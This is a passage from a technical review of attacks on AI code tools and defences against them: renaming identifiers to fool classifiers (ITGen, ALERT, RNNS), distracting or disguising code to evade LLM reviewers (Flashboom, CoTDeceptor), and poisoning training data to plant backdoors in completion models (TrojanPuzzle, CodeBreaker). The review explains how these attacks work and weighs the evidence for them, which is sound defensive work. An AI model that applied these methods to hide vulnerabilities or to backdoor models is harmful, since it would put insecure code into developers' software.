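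Capturing the traffic takes some work because it's encrypted, but Štorek and colleagues did it for several assistants. A firm has to capture it outside the editor, because a plug-in that can rewrite the request could also falsify a log. The firm also has to capture it after the last point where someone could interfere. If the firm buys access through a reseller, that point is on the reseller's servers, which the firm can't reach. It can then only send the same requests many times through both the reseller and a direct connection, and compare the answers.

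Jenko and colleagues also suggest that vendors interrupt the repeated querying the search requires. This is also untested, and the transfer results weaken the case for it, because an attacker can run the whole search on an open model, where no vendor sees the queries, and still get most of the effect.

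## Testing code classifiers against renamed identifiers: ITGen

ITGen only makes a classifier produce a wrong label, whereas XOXO, ShadowCode and INSEC lead an assistant to write insecure code. The attacker renames variables in a function until the classifier, for example, labels defective code as sound or fails to detect that two functions do the same job.

Huang and colleagues presented ITGen at a software engineering conference in 2025, where it won an award. They offer ITGen partly as a testing tool, because a developer can retrain a model on the examples that fooled it.

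### Why a name can change a label

Most research on these attacks uses CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, which are fairly small models pretrained on a large body of code and then fine-tuned on one task. These tasks include defect detection, clone detection, authorship attribution (identifying which of a fixed set of programmers wrote the code) and sorting short programs by the exercise they solve.

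A variable's name doesn't affect what a program does, but a classifier reads it as part of the text. If functions with a variable called "packet" happened to be defective more often in the training data, the model may treat that name as evidence of a defect. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) points out that a variable usually appears in several places, so one renaming changes the input at each of them. In *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, Wen, Hu and colleagues show a short Java program that a model assigned to a different exercise after they changed one name.

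### How the search picks the next name

ITGen had three well-known predecessors, all of which also rename variables and watch the classifier's confidence in the right label.

MHM picks variables at random and replaces their names with random ones from a fixed list. It uses the classifier's output to decide whether to keep each change. The new names can be long and unrelated to the code.

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents ALERT, an attack designed to rename variables to names a programmer might have used. ALERT blanks out a name, has a pre-trained code model fill the gap, and keeps the suggestions closest to the original. It then replaces the most influential variables first, choosing the name that most lowers the victim model's confidence, and tries a broader genetic search if that fails. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the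 Era of Language Models* (2025) disputes the claim that ALERT is a black-box attack, because its suggestions come from the base model that the victim was built on.

*A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduces RNNS, which collects real variable names from public code and maps them to vectors so that similar names are close together. If replacing one name with another lowers the classifier's confidence, RNNS searches further in that direction for the next candidates. It works through the variables one at a time.

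Huang and colleagues argue that earlier methods make too little use of failed attempts. ITGen represents each version of the code as a row of ones and zeros and records the classifier's response. It then uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and predicts which untested version is most promising. ITGen tests that version and uses the result to improve the next prediction.

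As with XOXO, there are far too many combinations of names to test them all. A search that chooses a name for one variable at a time skips most of them, but it can get stuck if the first name it chooses combines poorly with the later ones.

### Three renamings, worked through

Suppose a function copies a message into a buffer without checking its length. It has three variables, "length", "buffer" and "message", and the attacker has two candidate names for each, which makes 27 versions including the original. The classifier chooses between "defective" and "sound", so its label flips when its confidence in "defective" drops below 0.5. (All the numbers are invented.)

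| Version tested | Confidence in "defective" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 |
| New name for "length" | 0.72 |
| The same, plus the first candidate for "buffer" | 0.81 |
| New name for "length", plus the second candidate for "buffer" | 0.58 |
| The same, plus a new name for "message" | 0.44 |

The third version failed and raised the classifier's confidence again. Nine of the 27 versions, including this one, use the same name for "buffer", so the search can now give the other eight a low priority. The search reaches a wrong label with three renamings, and the function still lacks a length check.

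A simple search would also have worked in this case. ITGen's method should help more when the effect of one new name depends on another. For example, the other candidate for "length" might lower confidence only to 0.75 by itself, but to 0.40 when combined with the right new name for "buffer". A search that had already chosen the first candidate for "length" would never find that pair.

### Success rates, queries and naturalness

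Huang and colleagues report that ITGen's success rate was on average 47.98% higher than ALERT's and 69.70% higher than that of BeamAttack, which follows several promising sets of renamings at once. These are probably relative increases, so if ALERT succeeded 30% of the time, ITGen would succeed about 44% of the time.

Duan and colleagues later reran these attacks on three models, but they could test ITGen only on clone detection because its public code covers no other task. They compared the attacks with CODA, which borrows names and code structures from examples with the opposite label. They also compared them with their own attack, STRIKE, which uses a language model to rewrite parts of the code before renaming anything.

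| Attack | What it changes | Success rate on clone detection | Similarity to the original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIKE | Names and structure | 35.50% | 96.80% |
| CODA | Names and structure | 24.55% | 94.05% |
| ITGen | Names | 20.65% | 95.54% |
| ALERT | Names | 17.85% | 96.45% |
| BeamAttack | Names | 14.16% | 98.36% |

On this task, ITGen's lead over ALERT is about 16%, a third of what ITGen's own paper reports, and its lead over BeamAttack is about 46%. Duan and colleagues had an interest in STRIKE coming first, but not in how ITGen compared with ALERT. A result from one task isn't enough to disprove an average over nine models, but it suggests that ITGen's advantage varies a lot between tasks.

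ITGen's efficiency held up better. ITGen and CODA needed the fewest queries in this test, while ALERT and BeamAttack needed noticeably more. STRIKE fell in between, averaging 906 queries per function on CodeBERT and 932 on CodeGPT, so ITGen probably needs several hundred.

For the three older methods, Zhang, Ma and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, with 18 models. Averaging their results by task gives:

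| Task | ALERT: success / queries | MHM: success / queries | RNNS: success / queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 22.8% / 1,994 | 29.3% / 844 | 42.5% / 895 |
| Defect detection | 67.7% / 807 | 70.7% / 582 | 80.1% / 446 |
| Authorship | 52.9% / 996 | 69.1% / 708 | 75.2% / 899 |
| Sorting by exercise | 51.8% / 775 | 49.0% / 870 | 70.4% / 722 |

MHM beats ALERT on three of the four tasks here, whereas ALERT won every comparison in its own paper. This is probably mainly because Yang, Shi and colleagues made MHM use the natural names that ALERT had generated, while Zhang, Ma and colleagues let MHM use its own list. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) found a lower average for ALERT, 20.32% over three tasks.

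In a user study, people rated the naturalness of ALERT's examples 3.95 out of 5 and that of the original MHM's 2.18. Requiring natural names makes an attack harder. RNNS normally accepts only names similar in length and meaning to the name they replace. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues removed those limits, its success rate rose on all 18 models, by 2 to 18 percentage points.

The similarity scores in the ITGen table compare a model's internal representations of the code, so, like XOXO's CodeBLEU scores, they don't measure how natural a name looks. ITGen's score is slightly below ALERT's, which gives no reason to think its names are harder to notice. Odd names don't hinder the attack if a classifier runs automatically and no one reads the code afterwards.

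### What a wrong label is worth to an attacker

In these experiments, classifiers mislabeled benchmark code, and no vulnerability was put into a product. A classifier's mistake does harm only if someone acts on it, for example by merging a vulnerable function because a scanner rated it safe.

The success rates also include mistakes that don't help an attacker. Someone hiding a defect wants the classifier to label defective code as sound, but getting it to label sound code as defective counts as a success too. Duan and colleagues separate the two for STRIKE, which succeeded more than 98% of the time at hiding defects. There is no such breakdown for ITGen.

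That STRIKE result needs some caution. Duan and colleagues say the functions came from Juliet, a suite of C test programs. But the sizes of their training and test sets, and CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76%, exactly match the figures Zhang, Ma and colleagues give for Devign, a different collection. One of the two descriptions may be wrong.

In authorship attribution, avoiding identification is much easier than framing someone else. RNNS made CodeBERT attribute code to the wrong author 73.39% of the time, but to one chosen author out of 66 only 6.4% of the time.

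### Retraining on altered examples

Yang, Shi and colleagues retrained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on ALERT's examples. They report that accuracy against such examples rose by 87.59% for CodeBERT and 92.32% for GraphCodeBERT. Zhang, Ma and colleagues then attacked the retrained CodeBERT models with other methods, and separately retrained CodeBERT on examples from RNNS.

| Task and attack | Success before retraining | After retraining on ALERT's examples | After retraining on RNNS's examples |
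|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, RNNS | 69.18% | 95.37% | 40.46% |
| Defect detection, MHM | 50.51% | 92.23% | 23.69% |
| Authorship, RNNS | 73.39% | 51.88% | 19.81% |
| Authorship, MHM | 64.70% | 43.26% | 23.58% |
| Clone detection, RNNS | 46.50% | 12.90% | – |
| Clone detection, MHM | 39.66% | 28.17% | – |

Retraining on ALERT's adversarial examples made the clone detection and authorship attribution models harder to fool, but left the defect detector easier to fool than one that hadn't been retrained. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because ALERT's developers supplied the retrained models. Still, the result fits the XOXO experiments, where retraining also failed to protect a CodeBERT defect detector.

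RNNS's examples worked much better, perhaps because RNNS draws on a wider range of names, or because the researchers used a different training method. The models' ordinary accuracy didn't fall, but the protection varied by attack. On a set of Java exercises, it cut MHM's success rate from 74.03% to 6.65%, but ALERT's only from 50.50% to 42.91%.

Duan and colleagues retrained three clone-detection models on ITGen's examples. One retrained model correctly labelled 69.70% of a fixed set of ITGen examples, and another 93.41%. The three models correctly labelled an average of 77.69% of STRIKE's examples. These results are probably too optimistic, because a real attacker would run a new search against the retrained model instead of reusing old examples. A team that retrains its classifier should test it with fresh attacks, including some from at least one attack method that wasn't used in the retraining.

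### Normalising names first

Name normalisation guarantees that renaming local variables can't change a classifier's answer, just as it does for an assistant. It is easier to do for a classifier because the output is a label, which has no variable names to restore, and because the team can train the classifier on normalised code from the start.

Normalising identifiers removes whatever the classifier could legitimately learn from names. The loss is serious for authorship attribution, where a programmer's naming habits are part of the evidence, and probably smaller for clone detection, where two copies of a function may differ mainly in their names. A team can measure the loss by training the same classifier with and without normalisation.

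Attackers could still change the code's structure. When Duan and colleagues removed the renaming step from STRIKE, its average success rate over three tasks fell from 65–77%, depending on the model, to 29–38%. This suggests that normalisation would stop many of these attacks but far from all, though it is only a rough guide because they didn't test classifiers trained on normalised code.

### Voting over renamed copies

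EnBecome, the method in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026), runs the unchanged classifier on many altered copies of the same function. In each copy, it picks 90% of the identifiers at random and adds, replaces or deletes characters in them. It then returns the label that most copies received.

The attack usually depends on a specific combination of names, and random spelling changes tend to break it. In the invented example, the attacker lowered the confidence to 0.44, just enough to flip the label. If the classifier called 70 out of 100 scrambled copies "defective", the vote would restore the right answer.

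In defect detection, EnBecome cut the average attack success rate from 42.43% to 9.74% and reduced accuracy by only 0.29%. It needs no retraining or access to the weights, so a customer could put it in front of a commercial classifier. But it requires classifying 100 copies of each function, which is practical with a small model on a team's own hardware and much less so with a service that charges for each request.

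Han and colleagues also calculate how many identifiers an attacker could change without any chance of altering the vote. The average is 1.63. Successful attacks on defect detectors usually change more. In tests by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, they changed an average of about 2.2 to 4.1 variables, depending on the method and model. So the guarantee wouldn't cover a typical attack, and a team would rely mostly on the measured drop to 9.74%. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes to the code's structure.

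### Larger language models as classifiers

There is little evidence on newer models. Duan and colleagues tested STRIKE and CODA on StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B as defect detectors. On the Qwen model, STRIKE succeeded 99.96% of the time and CODA 96.18%. But that classifier labeled only 61.86% of functions correctly before any attack, and both attacks change structure as well as names, so the result is weak evidence about ITGen. Both models are also much smaller than those firms now use to review code.

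*HogVul*, by Yang, He and colleagues, likewise describes vulnerability detectors built on language models as susceptible to changes in wording and syntax, but the CoTDeceptor paper rates ITGen as ineffective against models that reason step by step. Until someone runs ITGen on a current large model, a team that uses one to label code should test it directly by taking functions the model labels correctly, renaming their variables at random a few hundred times, and counting how often the label changes. A model that fails this test needs normalisation or voting even without an attacker, and a model that passes could still be fooled by a guided search.

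## Judging an LLM code reviewer: Flashboom and CoTDeceptor

An LLM code reviewer answers in prose, so it can fail in more ways than a classifier that only outputs a label. It can list many other faults but miss the real one, or describe a risk correctly and then conclude that the code handles it. Flashboom adds code that distracts the reviewer. CoTDeceptor disguises malicious code so that a reviewer that reasons step by step judges it harmless.

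Both papers measure how much a reviewer loses under attack. That means little until a team knows how well the reviewer works without one.

### Flashboom: one headline, five reviewers

Li and colleagues presented Flashboom at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025. They tested it mainly on 128 vulnerable smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. In the table, an attack counts as successful if the model reported at least one vulnerability before the attack and none after it.

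| Model | Contracts flagged before the attack | Silenced by Flashboom | Silenced by adding random functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 27 | 26 (96.3%) | 9 (33.3%) |
| Gemma | 118 | 98 (83.1%) | 28 (23.7%) |
| Mistral | 128 | 58 (45.3%) | 5 (3.9%) |
| Mixtral | 128 | 35 (27.3%) | 4 (3.1%) |
| Phi | 127 | 22 (17.3%) | 0 |

The paper's headline figure, 96.3%, comes from CodeLlama, the weakest reviewer. CodeLlama flagged a problem in only 27 contracts, and harmless-sounding names alone stopped it from flagging 19 of those.

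Li and colleagues also tried the best added code from each of the five models on GPT-4o. Success ranged from 0% to 55%, and 11 of the 15 results were below 5%. An attacker who knows nothing about the reviewer would probably fail against GPT-4o, but one who can query it would pick the version that works.

The evidence that the attack works on a commercial product comes from a single contract. Before the attack, Copilot, then running on GPT-4o, listed seven problems in the contract, including the real one. After the attack, it listed ten but missed the real one. GitHub acknowledged the report within four days in November 2024 and was still working on a fix the following March.

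Human review may not help much here. In a user study of 36 developers, none noticed the added code, although 28 spotted cruder tricks such as misleading comments.

### CoTDeceptor: 14 categories out of 15

The CoTDeceptor preprint, from December 2025, claims success in 14 of 15 vulnerability categories against DeepSeek-R1 and in 10 against GPT-5. It reports success in 2 for an earlier method, CodeBreaker.

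DeepSeek-R1 had missed two of the categories before anyone disguised the code, and those are the only two in which CodeBreaker is credited with evading it. With them excluded, CoTDeceptor evaded DeepSeek-R1 in 12 of 13 categories, while CodeBreaker evaded it in none. This fairer count favours CoTDeceptor even more. By the same count, CoTDeceptor evaded GPT-5 in 9 of 14 categories.

In a separate table in the CoTDeceptor paper, the researchers use ticks and crosses to rate what Flashboom, ITGen and other attacks can evade. The paper reports measurements for only one rival, CodeBreaker, so no reported test supports the claim that ITGen fails against step-by-step reasoning. The table also marks Flashboom as non-transferable, which the Flashboom paper's measurements contradict.

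Li and colleagues say they used 500 vulnerable samples, but they report success by category, so the share of samples on which the attack succeeded is unknown. They list Gemini 3 Pro among the reviewers, but none of their tables includes a result for it. They also concede that the disguise occasionally changes what the code does, and if the change makes the code harmless, a reviewer is right to pass it.

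The test of coding agents covers one fault, a web application with its protection against forged requests switched off. The agents had to check the code and deploy it if it was safe. Codex, running recent GPT-5 models, and Qwen Code both caught the fault in the plain version. When the code was disguised, Codex found nothing wrong, while Qwen Code discussed the risk of forged requests but wrongly said the protection was on. A team that only checks whether the reviewer mentions the right topic would count Qwen Code's answer as a catch.

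### Paired tests

Neither paper's main results show how the reviewer responds to repaired code. In the Flashboom tests, four of the five models raised an alarm on at least 118 of the 128 contracts. This could mean that they recognized the vulnerabilities or that they flag most code, vulnerable or not.

A paired test separates the two. The tester gives the reviewer a vulnerable function and the same function after a developer fixed it, and the reviewer gets credit only if it flags the first and passes the second. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced this kind of test with its PrimeVul benchmark and found that an older benchmark had greatly overestimated detectors' performance. JITVUL applies the test to functions that a commit has just changed and supplies the surrounding project, which is closer to how a reviewer works in practice.

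Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 pairs. Reviewer A flags all 200 functions. Reviewer B flags 60 of the vulnerable ones and 20 of the repaired ones. F1 can't tell them apart:

A: 2 × 100 / (2 × 100 + 100 + 0) = 0.67

B: 2 × 60 / (2 × 60 + 20 + 40) = 0.67

The last two numbers in each denominator are the false alarms and the missed faults. Reviewer A gets no pairs right. Reviewer B might get 45 right, flag both versions in 15, pass both in 35 and get 5 backwards.

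A reviewer can also get pairs right by luck. One that flags each function at random with probability *p* gets *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right, which is 25% at most, and gets the same share backwards. Subtracting the backwards pairs from the right ones corrects for this, so a random reviewer scores about zero and Reviewer B scores 40.

### How recent models do

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran seven commercial and large open models on six sets of pairs, including PrimeVul and JITVUL. The models got between 6% and 25% of pairs right. These are five of the seven on the largest set, 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions:

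| Model | Right | Flags both | Passes both | Backwards | Right minus backwards | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 points | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 points | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 points | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 points | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 points | 0.52 |

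GPT-5.2 had the best or joint best F1 on five of the six sets, but it never ranked higher than fifth of seven on pairs. It flagged 84% of the repaired functions in the largest set. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models in all, most of them small and open, and 37 did no better than random flagging within the margin of error.

Earlier results look similar. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a JITVUL test in which GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.66 but got 1% of pairs right. The only result they found far above the rest is 64% on PrimeVul pairs, from a multi-agent system that first writes down what the code is supposed to do.

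These scores probably understate how well the models would do on a real project. Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, which the models couldn't see, and a repaired function looks more like a vulnerable one than ordinary code does. Nobody has measured how well people do on the same pairs. But false alarms aren't limited to repaired functions. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini flagged 54% of harmless functions and that CodeAstra, a model built to find vulnerabilities, flagged 70%.

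A test without repaired code can make a reviewer look much better. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that GPT-5.2 caught 93% of the faults in 100 short vulnerable programs. He counted a fault as caught if the answer contained a keyword for it, so just calling the code vulnerable wouldn't count, but a long list of possible problems might. The programs were also synthetic, with one fault each. GPT-5.2's 93% is therefore consistent with its 11% on pairs, and the 11% is the better guide to whether to trust an alarm.

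The hotel-software firm can build its own pairs from security fixes in its history. A model is unlikely to have seen these private fixes in training, but Cichoń and Dmitruk can't rule out that models saw the public sets. The firm should give the reviewer the usual prompt and context. It should also set the token limit high enough for a full answer, because GPT-5.2 gave no verdict 19% of the time when limited to 1,024 tokens. Forty pairs are enough to identify a reviewer that flags everything, but not to choose between two similar products. If a reviewer got 10 of the 40 right, its true rate could be between about 14% and 40%.

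### Testing with disguised code

A reviewer's score on plain code doesn't predict how well it resists attacks. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI for code, found little correlation between accuracy and robustness in vulnerability detectors and recommends measuring them separately.

Disguising vulnerable code can raise an LLM reviewer's detection as well as lower it, according to studies summarised in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026). If a test only checks whether the reviewer still flags the disguised code, a reviewer that flags any strange-looking code would do well without analysing what the code does.

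The firm can address this by applying the same harmless rewriting to both halves of a pair, which gives each fault four versions: vulnerable and repaired code, each plain and disguised. A reviewer that gets the plain pair right but flags both disguised versions has detected only the disguise. That may be acceptable, since honest contributors rarely need to obscure source code. The firm could make unexplained obfuscation a reason to reject a change, though nobody has tested how well that works against CoTDeceptor.

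### Reviewing smaller pieces

Models get worse at locating faults as files get longer. *If LLMs Would Just Look* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small Llama model's accuracy fell below 5% for code of more than 300 lines. The paper's tool, LOVA, directs the model to one line after another and measures how its attention changes. LOVA improved F1 by up to 5.3 times over other ways of using the same kind of model.

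LOVA looks like a natural defense against Flashboom because it makes the model look at the line that the attack draws attention away from. However, the LOVA experiments covered different languages, file lengths and model types, but not attacks. They also tested whether the model could locate a fault in code that had one, so the improvement doesn't show that LOVA would accept repaired code. LOVA also needs the model's attention weights, which most closed services don't provide.

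A firm with a closed reviewer could try a cruder method that the Flashboom paper suggests but doesn't measure. The firm would run the review several times, leaving out a different function each time. If leaving one out makes a new vulnerability appear in the report, that function is worth checking. The method may fail if the distracting code is spread across several functions, or if the reviewer needs the missing function to understand the rest.

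False alarms also add up over repeated reviews. If each review of a clean file had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, 20 reviews would produce at least one 88% of the time.

### Static analysis beside the reviewer

Static analysis should do better against Flashboom than against CoTDeceptor. Flashboom leaves the vulnerable code unchanged, so a rule that matched the code before will normally still match it. The Flashboom paper assumes that the developer uses no conventional scanner. CoTDeceptor, by contrast, discards any disguised code that scanners such as Bandit still flag.

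Thornton tested a scanner combined with an LLM reviewer on code with misleading comments. The comments had no statistically significant effect on any of his eight models. When he put the scanner's findings into the reviewer's prompt and asked it to verify them, four commercial models detected 96.9% of the faults. They also recovered 27 of the 57 faults they had missed earlier. Running the review twice, once with comments and once without, detected 96.1% at double the cost.

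A scanner with the right rules would have scored 100% alone, because Thornton had confirmed that static analysis could detect every fault in the set. The models scored 96.9%, so they must have dismissed or overlooked some correct findings. He didn't measure false alarms, so the experiment can't show how well the reviewer filtered them out. A team should therefore show the scanner's findings to the reviewer and also send them separately to a person, at least for serious types of fault. Otherwise, a correct finding could be lost if an attack makes the reviewer dismiss it.

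### Running the code

If a disguise preserves what malicious code does, a test that triggers the behaviour can still expose it. In the CoTDeceptor agent test, sending the application a forged request would have shown whether it accepted the request. Several of the 15 categories are settings, such as debug mode left on or certificate checks turned off, which a test can check in the running program.

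It is hard to know which conditions to test. The CoTDeceptor paper points out that malicious code may act only under rare conditions that ordinary tests never create. Neither attack paper measures how often running the code would have caught the attack. Unreviewed code should run only in an isolated environment, without real passwords or customer data.

Running code is more certain to help in building the paired test. Cichoń and Dmitruk's collection includes 1,541 pairs whose faults people had reproduced by running the code. The other labels are based on commits described as fixes. The firm can apply the same standard by keeping only pairs where a test fails on the old version and passes on the new one.

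### Training on disguised samples

Li and colleagues report that training a small detector, Qwen3-4B, on CoTDeceptor's output raised its F1 from 0.53 to 0.67. The detector found 78% of the malicious samples, up from 44%, but its precision fell from 67% to 58%.

All the published rates are consistent with a test of only nine malicious samples. If that is the size, training raised the number the model caught from four to seven and its false alarms from two to five. DeepSeek-V3.2, without the extra training, caught all nine with three false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 caught eight, even though CoTDeceptor had evaded it in 14 of 15 categories. As in the ITGen retraining tests, a fixed set of samples is probably much easier to detect than a fresh attack.

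*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* better shows what happens when the attacker tries again. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on altered code, then built new attacks against the trained model. The share of its correct detections that survived every type of alteration rose from 0.13% to 3.88%. However, the model detected only 24.7% of unaltered vulnerabilities, down from 31.0%, and attacks that renamed identifiers succeeded 90% of the time, up from 43%.

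## Checking for backdoors planted during training

The six attacks stop working once the altered text leaves the model's context, but a backdoor planted during training stays in the weights, so every copy of the model has it.

Cleaning the request is also less effective against a backdoor. Stripping comments would block a trigger that is an odd comment, but the trigger can also be ordinary code that the victim writes, such as the line that chooses an encryption mode. Cleaning can't remove that line, because the assistant needs to see it to complete it.

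### Three generations of poisoned completion models

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues used triggers of this kind. They poisoned two code-completion models, one built on GPT-2 and one on Pythia, a design Microsoft had used in Visual Studio. The training code came from 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. For each attack, they added at least 800 ordinary files containing a bad security choice: a weak encryption mode, an obsolete SSL protocol, or too few iterations when turning a password into a key.

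After the GPT-2 model was trained on the poisoned data, its top suggestion was the weak encryption mode 100% of the time, up from 0%. The rate rose from 2.2% to 90.5% for the obsolete protocol and from 0.6% to 77.4% for the low iteration count. Pythia was harder to poison. Its top suggestion was the obsolete protocol 39.5% of the time and never the weak encryption mode. Neither model lost noticeable accuracy on other code. A static analyser had already narrowed the encryption and protocol choices to a short list, which made the attacker's job easier than getting a model to write a whole insecure line.

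Schuster and colleagues could also target a single project by tying the insecure choice to text that its files share, such as a copyright notice. When they altered the GPT-2 model's weights directly, the weak encryption mode was the model's first suggestion in 73.6% of the target's files and 0.3% of other files. When they only added training data, the figures were 49.5% and 22.0%, so the attack also affected many developers outside the target project.

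These poisoned files contained the insecure code in plain sight, where a scanner could find it. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that hide it. The first, COVERT, puts the poisoned code inside a docstring, a block of documentation that scanners usually ignore. The second, also called TrojanPuzzle, also uses a docstring but leaves out the most suspicious part of the payload, which is the insecure code that the attacker wants the model to write. Each poisoned file fills the gap with a random word and repeats that word in a second place. After enough examples, the model learns to copy the text in the second place into the gap. In the victim's own file, the second place holds the missing part, so the model writes a complete payload that never appeared in its training data.

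They fine-tuned CodeGen models on Python files, 160 of which were poisoned. In this table, an attack succeeds if at least one of ten suggestions contains the payload, averaged over four types of weakness:

| Attack | 350 million parameters, 0.2% of files poisoned | 350 million parameters, 0.1% poisoned | 2.7 billion parameters, 0.2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in plain sight | 41.9% | 36.3% | 35.4% |
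| COVERT | 41.3% | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 20.0% | 18.5% |

The smaller model did this about 4% of the time before any poisoning. A developer who sees only one suggestion would see the payload less often than the table indicates. The researchers also reported the best of three temperature settings.

COVERT and TrojanPuzzle hide the payload only during training, so an ordinary scanner can flag it once the model writes it into a developer's file. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CodeBreaker, which uses GPT-4 to rewrite the insecure payload until scanners stop flagging it, without changing what it does. The poisoned model then suggests the disguised version.

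For cross-site scripting, with a comment as the trigger, the version of CodeBreaker's payload disguised to evade GPT-4 appeared in 141 to 185 of 400 suggestions, depending on the length of training. TrojanPuzzle's payload appeared in 14 to 45. Without the trigger, CodeBreaker's payload appeared at most once. But when the trigger was an arbitrary line of code, after one round of training it appeared in 161 of 400 suggestions with the trigger and 80 without it. A backdoor that appears this often without its trigger would show up in ordinary testing, if the tester recognised the disguised code as insecure.

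The disguises worked well against the checkers of the time. Across 15 types of weakness, GPT-4 flagged 14% of the disguises, and CodeQL, which the attack hadn't used to build them, flagged about 6%. Newer reviewers may do much better, as DeepSeek-R1 did against CodeBreaker in the CoTDeceptor tests.

### Is training really out of reach?

An attacker can poison a model's training data without access to the training process, by publishing code that someone later collects. Schuster and colleagues found that about 600 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, put a project among the top 5,000 in Python, and that online services claimed to sell stars. Jenko and colleagues describe access to a model's training as "typically out of reach" for an attacker, and Yang and colleagues give a similar reason for preferring ShadowCode. They are right about a service that is already running, because training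 that has finished can't be poisoned.

The better reason for doubt was the amount of text an attacker seemed to need. Earlier work often assumed that an attacker had to control 0.1% of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

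Those 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total, which was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. The number needed may not be exactly constant, because the main experiment tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents. The attack failed with 100, so the true threshold could have more than doubled between the smallest and largest models without the experiment detecting it. Even then, it would have grown far more slowly than the training data, which increased twentyfold.

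Aghakhani and colleagues had seen the same pattern in code. Halving the share of poisoned files hardly changed their results (see the table), and cutting it to a third made no clear difference for the one weakness they tested. They used small models and tested only fine-tuning, but their payloads were real vulnerabilities.

The trigger in the 250-document experiment only made the model produce gibberish, not insecure code, and a developer would notice gibberish at once. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. In these experiments too, the number of poisoned samples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether subtly insecure code would take more samples to teach than gibberish.

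They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. More training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor. These attacks could still be practical, but the experiments don't carry a backdoor from a public repository into a commercial coding assistant. A team that fine-tunes an open model on public code has more reason to worry, because Aghakhani and colleagues tested a similar setup.

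### Scanning the training data

Suppose the hotel-software firm builds its own assistant by fine-tuning an open model on 80,000 public files, 160 of which an attacker planted.

Running a static analyser over the training files is an obvious first check. When Aghakhani and colleagues left the insecure code in plain sight, a single rule for the scanner Semgrep found every poisoned file. Scanners miss the payloads that COVERT hides in docstrings, but a plain text search for a known payload would find them. That search would miss TrojanPuzzle's poisoned files because they don't contain the complete payload.

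The firm could instead delete all comments and docstrings before training. That would remove the poison in both COVERT and TrojanPuzzle without anyone having to recognise it, though the model would learn less about how descriptions relate to code. CodeBreaker's payload would remain, because it is in the code itself.

Removing near-duplicates might help too. The 160 files in TrojanPuzzle were 16 slightly different copies of each of ten originals. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that an attacker could add random comments to make the copies less alike. If the firm deletes comments before it looks for duplicates, that trick fails, but an attacker could also start from more originals.

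### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

These two methods look for poisoned samples by their effect inside a model, so both need a model already trained on the suspect data. The defender runs each sample through the model and records its internal representation of that sample, which is a long list of numbers.

Spectral signatures assume that poisoned samples pull the representations in a common direction. If *r*ᵢ is the representation of sample *i*, *r̄* the average, and *v* the direction in which the representations vary most, each sample gets an outlier score:

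*s*ᵢ = ((*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) · *v*)²

The defender discards the samples with the highest scores. Activation clustering compresses the representations to a few dimensions, splits them into two groups and treats one group as poisoned.

Schuster and colleagues gave both methods an unrealistic advantage, letting the defender use some of the attacker's own poisoned files as examples. The results were still poor:

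| Model and attack | Clustering: poison caught / clean files flagged | Spectral: poison caught / clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encryption mode | 86.0% / 81.0% | 80.0% / 83.2% |
| GPT-2, SSL protocol | 75.0% / 45.0% | 43.0% / 48.8% |
| GPT-2, encryption mode, one project | 92.3% / 41.2% | 82.7% / 89.8% |
| GPT-2, SSL protocol, one project | 73.0% / 42.9% | 57.0% / 57.2% |
| Pythia, encryption mode | 100.0% / 87.5% | 39.0% / 54.8% |
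| Pythia, SSL protocol | 100.0% / 33.6% | 98.0% / 20.5% |
| Pythia, encryption mode, one project | 100.0% / 54.9% | 42.3% / 50.1% |
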